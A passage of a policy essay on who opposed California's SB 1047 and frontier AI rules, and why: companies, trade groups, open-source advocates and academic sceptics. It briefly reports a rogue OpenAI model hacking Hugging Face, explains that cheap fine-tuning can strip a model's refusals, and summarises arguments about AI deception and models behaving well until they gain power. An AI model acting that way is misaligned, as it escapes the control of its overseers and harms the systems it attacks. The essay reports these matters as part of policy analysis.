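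Meta's commitment to openness has varied. Its Muse Spark model of April 2026 was closed, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. In July Meta nevertheless signed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. It seems to have wanted to keep the option of publishing weights even when it was not doing so for its best model. In August the company released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-source AI the same day. Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

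IBM sells software and consulting to other businesses, and its subsidiary Red Hat sells support for open-source software. According to the Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for ‘precision regulation’ of artificial intelligence*, IBM's Christina Montgomery used the Senate hearing where Altman proposed licences to call for "precision regulation", by which she meant regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM has since argued, in an article on IT-Online, that licensing risks regulatory capture and would harm smaller companies and open-source developers.

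IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, does accept regulation. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he cites bank regulators, who oversee what a bank does with AI, such as in payments or customer service, and do not treat AI as a separate technology. This approach would suit IBM commercially, because rules on uses would fall largely on banks, which are among its main customers, while rules on models would fall on IBM and other model developers.

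Nvidia sells chips for training and running AI models, so it stands to lose from any rule that reduces the amount of computing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also attacked the case for frontier safety rules more bluntly than IBM or Meta. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* quotes him asking why others in the industry wanted regulations "to suffocate startups", echoing Andreessen's argument.

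In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and technology companies worried that Washington would respond by restricting open models in general. Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 companies in the letter against such restrictions. Three days later Nvidia published another letter, arguing that blanket restrictions would weaken cyberdefence and leave everyone dependent on "a few closed providers".

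The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) points out that Nvidia may profit from a move to open models, because they are cheaper and customers could spend more of their AI budgets on hardware. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, found Huang's argument compelling when they met and doubted that anyone could put this "genie" back in the bottle. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang had time for private meetings but would not testify in public.

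### Trade associations and think tanks

A trade association's members have conflicting interests, so it tends to ask for policies that suit nearly all of them. In the dispute over frontier models, business associations asked for one national rule instead of many state ones, and for little liability when a customer or third party misuses a model. Both would help cloud companies, chipmakers and model developers.

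Opposition to regulation can produce odd alliances. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists opponents of the bill and quotes one of them, Freedom with AI, calling the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". The list also includes TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and Google is a member of both. Chamber of Progress says its own corporate partners have no vote on its positions.

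The free-market think tanks are less interested in which companies gain. They argue that people should be free to develop a technology until someone shows that it does harm, and that the law should then deal with the harm. They mainly oppose the precautionary principle, under which developers would have to show that something is safe first. The R Street Institute in Washington credits the internet's success to Congress's decision in the 1990s not to solve every hypothetical problem in advance. In an article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047, R Street fellow Adam Thierer describes American technology law as "ex-post and responsive", meaning that penalties follow harm. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another free-market group, warns that government approval before release would create "a false sense of security".

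The internet is a good precedent for harms that start small and that legislators can correct, but Labenz's objection about pandemics applies here too. Chilson's warning applies to the licences Altman wanted but not to SB 1047, which did not require officials to approve a model before its release.

### The letters against SB 1047

Business groups and think tanks made their fullest case in letters to California politicians. In May 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to a Senate committee on behalf of ten associations. SIIA (2024), the software industry's association and one of the ten, published the letter. In June ten policy specialists, including Thierer, Chilson and staff of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and ALEC Action, signed a letter that the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published.

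The campaign grew in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, and the California Chamber of Commerce sent legislators *Vote "No" on SB 1047* before the final votes. NetChoice (2024), a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, signed a joint letter to Newsom with R Street, Chamber of Progress, the startup group Engine, the libertarian think tank TechFreedom and three other groups. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that Charles Koch co-founded, signed none of these letters.

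The table sorts the main arguments by how far they reach. Each name stands for the document that the organisation published.

| Argument | Source | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Developers seeking an exemption had to rule out hazardous capabilities before training | SIIA; International Center for Law & Economics | This bill, until June |
| Nobody could tell which models had "similar performance" to those over the threshold | SIIA | This bill, until June |
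| Developers risked perjury charges | SIIA | This bill, until August |
| Cloud companies had to identify customers and predict which would deploy a covered model | SIIA; California Chamber of Commerce | This bill |
| Cloud prices vary too much for anyone to determine an average market price | NetChoice | Any law with a similar cost threshold |
| As computing gets cheaper, a rival can train an equal model later and escape the law | International Center for Law & Economics | Any law with a cost threshold |
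| Size is a poor measure of danger | SIIA; California Chamber of Commerce | Any law with a computing or cost threshold |
| The federal government should set the rules | SIIA; California Chamber of Commerce; U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Any state law |
| Companies will leave California | SIIA; International Center for Law & Economics | Any strict state law |
| Developers cannot control what others do with a model | SIIA; International Center for Law & Economics; California Chamber of Commerce; NetChoice | Any law that makes developers answer for misuse |
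| The harms are theoretical | NetChoice | Any law against a kind of catastrophe that has not yet happened |
| The law should punish misuse and leave development alone | SIIA; California Chamber of Commerce; NetChoice | Any frontier safety rule |

Wiener amended the bill to meet several of the specific objections, but he could not meet the general ones without abandoning it. In June the think-tank signatories were still asking for either substantial changes or withdrawal. By late August the California Chamber was telling legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" would be enough. NetChoice and its co-signatories acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted several amendments in good faith, but still wanted a veto because the bill regulated development instead of misuse.

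Some of the August objections misdescribed the bill. The California Chamber compared AI developers to engine designers who are automatically liable for any dangerous car built around their engine, but the final text required only reasonable care. The Chamber also complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but phishing would have counted only if it led to harm on the catastrophic scale the bill defined.

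The harms were theoretical, as the opponents charged, in the sense that nobody had used an AI model to kill large numbers of people. But a law meant to prevent the first such attack has to be passed before it happens. NetChoice and its co-signatories also cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills by themselves and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, a person could still misuse a model's existing capabilities to develop weapons, a risk the bill addressed.

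The argument about size was stronger, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. But it supports using a different test, and possibly a law that covers more developers, which none of the signatories wanted.

The appeal to federal action was reasonable in 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models and share safety test results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing guidance on testing. The U.S. Chamber said SB 1047 was premature and duplicated this work. But Donald Trump cancelled the executive order in January 2025.

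### What a national standard would contain

Nearly all these groups preferred national rules to fifty sets of state rules, but they disagreed about what the national rules should require. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) shows that the large companies were already divided in July 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new agency to license the most capable models. Google and IBM preferred to leave AI to the agencies that already regulate each industry, and Meta had not taken a position on licences. Paul Barrett of New York University predicted that companies would support regulation in general and then find fault with every actual bill. A year later, Microsoft was among the companies that sent legislators long letters about SB 1047, which did not require licences. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) lists Microsoft among the technology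 giants opposing the bill.

The companies' support for federal rules may still have been sincere, since a company can reasonably want one regulator and object to a state that acts first. Huang complained in November 2025 that state laws could produce "50 new regulations", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). A month later he called federal regulation "the wisest" course, as The American Bazaar reports. In its May 2024 letter, the California Chamber said it could consider legislation requiring safety protocols based on NIST's standards once NIST had finished them. The U.S. Chamber likewise accepted "an important and appropriate role" for government.

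The think tanks wanted a national framework mainly to restrain the states. In his testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads," R Street fellow Adam Thierer cited with approval a request by Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, that Congress override state AI laws, including Colorado's. R Street did want Congress to pass a framework, but a light one that did not regulate hypothetical harms. Americans for Prosperity had argued in 2023 that existing laws were enough and that the agencies responsible for consumer protection, discrimination and finance should enforce them. A bill like Obernolte's, which would require audits and risk assessments in exchange for a single national rule, would give large companies something they had asked for. It would free companies from state laws, as the free-market groups wanted, but impose duties those groups had opposed from the start.

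A single set of rules saves startups money too, but they have reason to worry about who writes it. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, a startup that published open models, told Axios in 2023 that he was wary of any line that let "a handful of firms" continue cutting-edge research and shut out everyone else. The California Chamber proposed a national approach as an alternative to SB 1047, and cited the voluntary commitments many of its members had made to the Biden White House as evidence that they supported one. Perault said startups had been left out of the negotiations over those commitments.

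## Open-source developers and advocates

Most of the objections in the business groups' letters applied to any company that trained a large model. Developers who give their models away also objected that SB 1047 would have made them answer for some of what a model did after its release, when they no longer controlled it. Meta, startups such as Stability AI, and the nonprofit Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, all raised this objection.

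They often call such models "open source", after software whose code anyone may read and reuse. The comparison is loose. Anyone can run and alter a model's weights, but the weights are billions of numbers, which even a skilled programmer cannot read the way they would read source code. Many developers also attach conditions to their weights that open-source software licences do not allow.

### Control after release

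A developer who publishes a model's weights gives every user a copy of the model. The developer cannot recall those copies, see what people do with them, or stop people from training the model to answer questions it used to refuse. OpenAI, by contrast, can cut off a customer who misuses its models.

Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, explained how open-source development conflicted with SB 1047 a week before the legislative session ended. The bill required developers to guard against misuse and harmful modification of their models, and to make an AI system's actions traceable to the model behind it. Brooks, who ran public policy at Stability AI, compared the tracing duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Earlier drafts had also required a way to shut a model down, although people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over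 eight million times in the previous month.

By then the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told the open-source community in June that it could "rest easy". The committee's text also required tracing only "to the extent reasonably possible", and developers can do little tracing once a model is published. The main difficulty was the duty to guard against misuse, because users can remove any safeguard that a developer trains into the weights.

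But Brooks overstated that duty by writing that developers had to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses. He compared this to fraud committed through messaging apps. By late August, the bill required reasonable care, and it counted losses on that scale mainly when they came from attacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight.

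### Who answers for a modified model

The first draft of SB 1047 treated every modified copy of a model as a derivative of the original, however much training someone had added. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the bill, quotes an amendment under which a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Later in June the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. This changed little for the smallest covered model, trained with 10^26 operations, but for a model trained with 10^27 it lowered the limit from 25 percent to 3 percent, so responsibility would have passed to the modifier much sooner.

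The limit was still far above what it takes to change a model. The table applies the committee's figures for GPT-4's training data and for fine-tuning to a hypothetical model that just meets the bill's thresholds. It assumes that the model was trained on as much text as GPT-4 and that processing a token costs the same in fine-tuning as in training.

| | Tokens | Operations | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
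| Original training | 13 trillion | 10^26 | $100 million |
| Most fine-tuning for which the original developer answers | 3.9 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| Fine-tuning that begins to change behaviour | 200,000 | 1.5 × 10^18 | $1.50 |

The original developer would have been responsible for modifications almost 20 million times larger than one that costs about as much as a cup of coffee.

Such a small amount of fine-tuning cannot teach a model much virology, but it may train the model to stop refusing, which is dangerous if the model can already explain how to make a virus deadlier. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to assume that the refusals will fail and test what the model can do without them. The developer can do this by first training the refusals out of its own copy. Before the committee rewrote it, the bill counted dangerous capabilities that appeared only after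 outside experts had modified a model to demonstrate them. It is much harder to predict what a model could do after someone spends $20 million training it further, because the developer cannot try every dataset that someone else might use.

The August amendments helped people who modify models more than people who publish them. Calvin explains that no agency could change the new $10 million exemption for fine-tuning, whereas the June version would have let the Frontier Model Division alter the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. But the bill also kept the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost $30 million at the prices in the table, so the $10 million figure would have mattered only after prices fell by two-thirds. The original developer also remained responsible for any modification too small to make the modifier responsible.

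Original developers gained more from the change to "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply in negligence cases, and from the new limit on their liability for what others did with their models. In Calvin's example, the developer of a safe model would not be liable if a criminal turned it into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one from scratch just as easily.

Brooks objected that a jury would decide what "reasonable" meant, and only at trial. This was a fair worry, particularly for open developers, because a company earns little directly from a model it gives away. Even a small chance of a large lawsuit may be reason enough to keep the weights private.

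### Two statements in 2023

Open release had influential supporters before SB 1047 existed. In July 2023 Meta published a three-sentence statement of support for its release of Llama 2. The statement praised open innovation and did not mention regulation. Its signatories included Andreessen, Horowitz and five others from their firm, three leaders of Y Combinator, and executives from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Many signatories were academics, but the investors and chipmakers clearly stood to benefit, because free models save startups money and chipmakers sell more when more companies run models on their own machines.

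Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, collected over 1,800 signatures. Only two of the first 82 names on its list also appear under Meta's statement: Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, which hosts open models online, and the investor John Borthwick.

Some signatories had a commercial stake in openness, including three people from Mistral, a French startup that publishes open models, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, also signed. But the signatories also included Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, who study how AI systems harm the people subjected to them, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, signed alongside Anjney Midha of a16z, who later led his firm's attack on SB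 1047.

The statement's signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They wanted investment in openness to support independent research into AI's risks, tools to help regulators monitor large AI systems, and easier entry for new developers.

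The statement warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power, which is a version of the regulatory-capture argument, but none of this amounts to opposition to regulation. It named no bill and did not say which kind was wrong. Kak and Midha could both sign because each could interpret the phrase differently, and the signatories admitted that they disagreed about how to manage and release open models. This fits Hajer's description of a discourse coalition, whose members repeat the same argument without sharing a plan.

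### The letter on SB 1047

No open-source organisation was on the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents in June 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce made their argument instead, telling the committee that the shutdown duty would make it harder for developers to open-source their models. The open-source groups Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote jointly to Senator Wiener on 8 August. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes language models.

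They asked him to:

- define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, in consultation with open-source developers, academics and businesses
- reconsider the duty to identify tests that would show a model and its derivatives to be safe
- require the Frontier Model Division to keep its computing thresholds up to date and to relax them as models proved harmless
- widen the definition of an open-source model to include releases with legal or technical restrictions.

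Wiener's amendments a week later met some of these requests. They replaced "reasonable assurance", abolished the Division, and required developers to record their tests before release rather than specify them before training. Calvin's summary lists no change to the definition of open source, but in the June text that definition mattered mainly for an advisory committee that was to consider incentives such as tax credits.

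Like the investors, the three organisations argued in their letter that the bill was vague, that its thresholds would soon catch smaller developers and that nobody can control what strangers do with a general-purpose tool. But they did not threaten to leave California or warn of prison, and they thanked Wiener's staff for being willing to talk. They also praised CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which the investors had not mentioned. They described themselves as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and wanted the law to divide duties between a model's developers and its deployers according to what each can do, whereas Midha had wanted no liability for developers.

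Other open-source advocates wrote more like the investors. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* called the proposed regulator "politically-controlled" and said that anyone who trained a large, expensive model in California would be criminally liable.

The letter's main analogy was weak. The three organisations wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. SB 1047 did not require promises about crimes of that size. It addressed models that might give people dangerous expertise, which a word processor does not do. Calvin's example is a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon.

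Mozilla became less conciliatory over the month. When it published the letter, Mozilla (2024) called the harms that the bill addressed theoretical so far, an argument that NetChoice also used. After the bill passed, Mozilla thanked Wiener again but said that SB 1047 would make AI "less safe — not more" and asked Governor Newsom to "pursue alternatives", which in practice meant a veto. Its main example was that the bill did not require regulators to update the computing thresholds as AI proved safe. This was a poor example because the committee's June text had already called for yearly updates and for advice from the open-source community.

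### The reply on misuse

Supporters of the bill answered that it did not forbid anyone to publish a model. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explanation on the same website as Calvin's summary, a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably judging it safe. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on an early draft, found only one open model near the threshold, the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta had not yet released. At first, then, the rule would have restricted Meta, one of the world's richest companies, and smaller open developers only if Meta stopped publishing its models.

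They argued that models should be tested before release because publication is irreversible. If OpenAI discovers that a model helps people make weapons, it can correct or withdraw the model the same day, whereas Meta can correct only the next version because the old one stays on other people's computers. Outside researchers may find the flaw sooner in an open model, as the Mozilla statement argued, but so may people who want to exploit it. The Assembly committee thought that criminals would find closed models harder to abuse, but that independent experts could not examine how those models work.

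Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026 a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Hugging Face fought the attack with a Chinese open-weight model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without those restrictions. It is weaker evidence that open models would help defend against biological weapons, since a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software patch.

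### Meta's changes of course

Many developers had built on Meta's Llama models and would be affected by what the company did next. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a hint that Meta might open-source less. Zuckerberg thereby accepted a premise of SB 1047, that a developer should consider whether a model is safe before publishing it.

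Meta released the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, then returned to openness in August. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejected the argument that people can be safe from AI only if very few of them control it. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants a single trusted laboratory to build superintelligence, but it doesn't address those who want Meta to test a model before publishing it, as Meta now does.

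In October Meta published Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the model Meta had promised to open in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two desktop computers. Before releasing it, Meta gave it extra safety training and checked it against its own framework for the most severe risks. SB 1047 would have required similar steps and an outside audit for a covered model, and imposed penalties if a violation led to harm. Meta also limited commercial use, so the model would probably not have counted as open source under the bill, whose narrow definition Mozilla had criticised.

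### Chinese models and the letters of July 2026

While Meta hesitated, Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models. BNN Bloomberg names Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the best American systems. American startups came to depend on the Chinese models. *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that 80 percent of the American open-source AI startups that pitched to a16z had built on them.

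Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that it would let China take the lead. Newsom vetoed the bill, but China still took the lead in open-weight models. American companies' decisions to keep their best models closed are a more likely cause than regulation.

The startups' dependence became a political problem when officials in Washington discussed banning Chinese models. On 22 July 2026 the Little Tech Association and 179 startups published a letter opposing a ban. According to Huxiu, nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, and they warned that a complete ban would put many companies out of business.

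Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its signatories grew from 25 organisations to more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) that the signatories admitted open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

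A commentary in Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) criticised the open letter by Microsoft and other organisations supporting open-weight models for borrowing the open-source argument that transparency makes software safer. People cannot read weights the way they read code, so openness instead allows more testing. This has some value, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find a dangerous capability before a criminal does.

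The open-source organisations Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation signed this letter with a16z, Y Combinator and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group that a16z and Y Combinator founded in 2025, also signed, so three signatories represent the two investors' interests. Neither Huxiu nor Xinhua names a civil-liberties group or an AI ethics critic among the signatories, though such groups and critics had been prominent in the Mozilla statement. The letter is evidence that open-source organisations and investors acted together against restrictions on open models, but not that Mozilla and Hugging Face had joined a16z in opposing audits or safety protocols.

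TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI was absent at first but later signed the letter. OpenAI is the main supplier of closed models, and the companies it joined wanted to reduce dependence on them. Anthropic had not signed by 28 July.

The signatories also had different stakes in Chinese models. Many startups build on them, while Meta competes with them and might gain customers from a ban. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg nevertheless opposed restricting foreign open models and instead asked Washington to remove obstacles for American ones. He wanted more freedom for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had promised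 to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models. Competition with China had given nearly all the opponents of SB 1047 a reason to resist regulation in 2024, but two years later officials used it to justify restricting the models on which many of those opponents' businesses relied.

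## Academic sceptics of catastrophic risk

Professors who opposed SB 1047 were harder for legislators to dismiss than companies, investors and open-source groups, which stood to lose something from the bill. The professors made different claims, though other opponents often cited them as if they agreed with one another. Yann LeCun thought that current methods would not lead to dangerously capable AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of catastrophic risk were too weak to justify restrictions, and that safety depended on how people used a model. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and a group at the University of California feared that the bill would harm academic research. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Narayanan, for example, told a conference in 2026 that he and Kapoor were "not AI skeptics", and he expects AI to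 change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

### LeCun and the limits of language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and later supported SB 1047. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S."

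LeCun's argument is about language models, which learn by predicting the next token in a text. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he estimated that such a model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^15 bytes in total, 50 times as much as the model. He concluded that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works, and that a machine without this knowledge cannot plan well.

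He also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of staying on course, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent and permanent, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it.

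LeCun accepted rules on AI products but opposed rules on research and development. In May 2024 he compared worrying about how to control superhuman AI to worrying about jet airliner safety in 1925, because, he said, nobody yet had a design for a system smarter than a house cat. The best reply is that a model can be dangerous without being smarter than a cat in every way. SB 1047 covered models that help people make weapons or attack infrastructure, and writing malicious software requires little knowledge of the physical world. If LeCun was right about what models could do, developers would have spent money on tests that their models easily passed, but the bill would not have blocked any releases.

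### Why risk estimates may be too weak for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, asked how anyone could justify a figure such as a 10 percent chance of extinction. Insurers use records of past accidents, but there are no past cases of people losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median for forecasters with good track records was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

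A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet their answers differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores are almost the same. Under a common scoring rule, the average difference over all events is about 0.0001, and each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before it could be distinguished from chance. Under another rule, it would take about a trillion.

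Forecasters could therefore exaggerate rare risks without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that they do, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, in their view, anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify it. They argued that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

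Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that numerical forecasts let people track who is usually right about AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted this for milestones such as test scores. A reader commenting on their essay made the more damaging point that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast with no record of past cases to support it.

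They still wanted governments to adopt policies that would help across a wide range of possible risk levels, including negligible risk. By that standard, SB 1047's duties to publish a protocol and report incidents are easier to defend than its ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", because the ban would require a court to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

### Safety and use

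Narayanan and Kapoor made their other argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. A model asked to write it has no access to the web page behind the link, so it can prevent phishing only by refusing to write any emails. They made a similar point about biological weapons, arguing that most of what a terrorist would ask is ordinary biology.

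Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and co-founded the education company Coursera, brought this argument into the campaign against SB 1047. In his newsletter in June 2024, he cited Narayanan and Kapoor and compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Ng accepted some rules on uses, and the following month he welcomed a Senate bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves.

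The original essay was more qualified than Ng's slogan. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which a model should always refuse to make. They also made four recommendations:

- place the main defences against misuse outside the model, as email filters are
- judge a model by how much risk it adds to what people can already do with other tools
- use adversarial testing to get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do
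- have outsiders lead the tests, because a developer has little reason to look for dangers it cannot fix.

The last two are close to what SB 1047 required, although the bill let developers run the tests themselves, subject to an outside audit. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that developers should, morally speaking, bear some of the social cost of misuse, and that anyone hosting a model should monitor for misuse and report it. Anjney Midha's "zero liability at the model layer" is much more favourable to developers.

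Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, answered in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right, and the dispute is mostly about which harms call for which kind of safeguard. An email filter stops phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. If a model gives expert advice on making a virus deadlier, it is less clear what would prevent the harm, apart from checks on who can buy the materials.

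### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which expanded these arguments into a general account of AI. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They intend "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the coming decades and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that people can control.

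The prediction depends on treating the invention of methods, the development of products and their spread through the economy as separate steps. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later steps are slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Safety concerns slow the later steps further where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

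Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but deny that people must therefore hand over power. They say people could audit and monitor AI systems, give each one only the access it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect companies to want such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business, and they want regulation where that incentive is too weak.

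They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. An asteroid with an estimated 2 percent chance of hitting Earth is a speculative risk in this sense, since better measurements will show whether it is on course. They doubt the misalignment scenario because an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy them would not be given more responsibility. They acknowledge that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power, and that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. But they regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

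Their policy is resilience, or preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. The measures fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems
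- early-warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and help for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI
- promoting competition and open models, and dividing oversight among several regulators.

They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. They reject "nonproliferation", attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce as training got cheaper, and would leave many businesses dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses.

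*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that gradual early effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. The history of electricity is evidence of how quickly people reorganise factories, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that may do part of the reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is also narrower than its title suggests. They excluded military AI, and the legal review site Jotwell pointed out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

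### What the authors wrote next

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, and said they were turning their original essay into a book. Their next major statement on regulation, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI's effect on jobs but thought AI dangerous enough for the government to stop companies from releasing some products.

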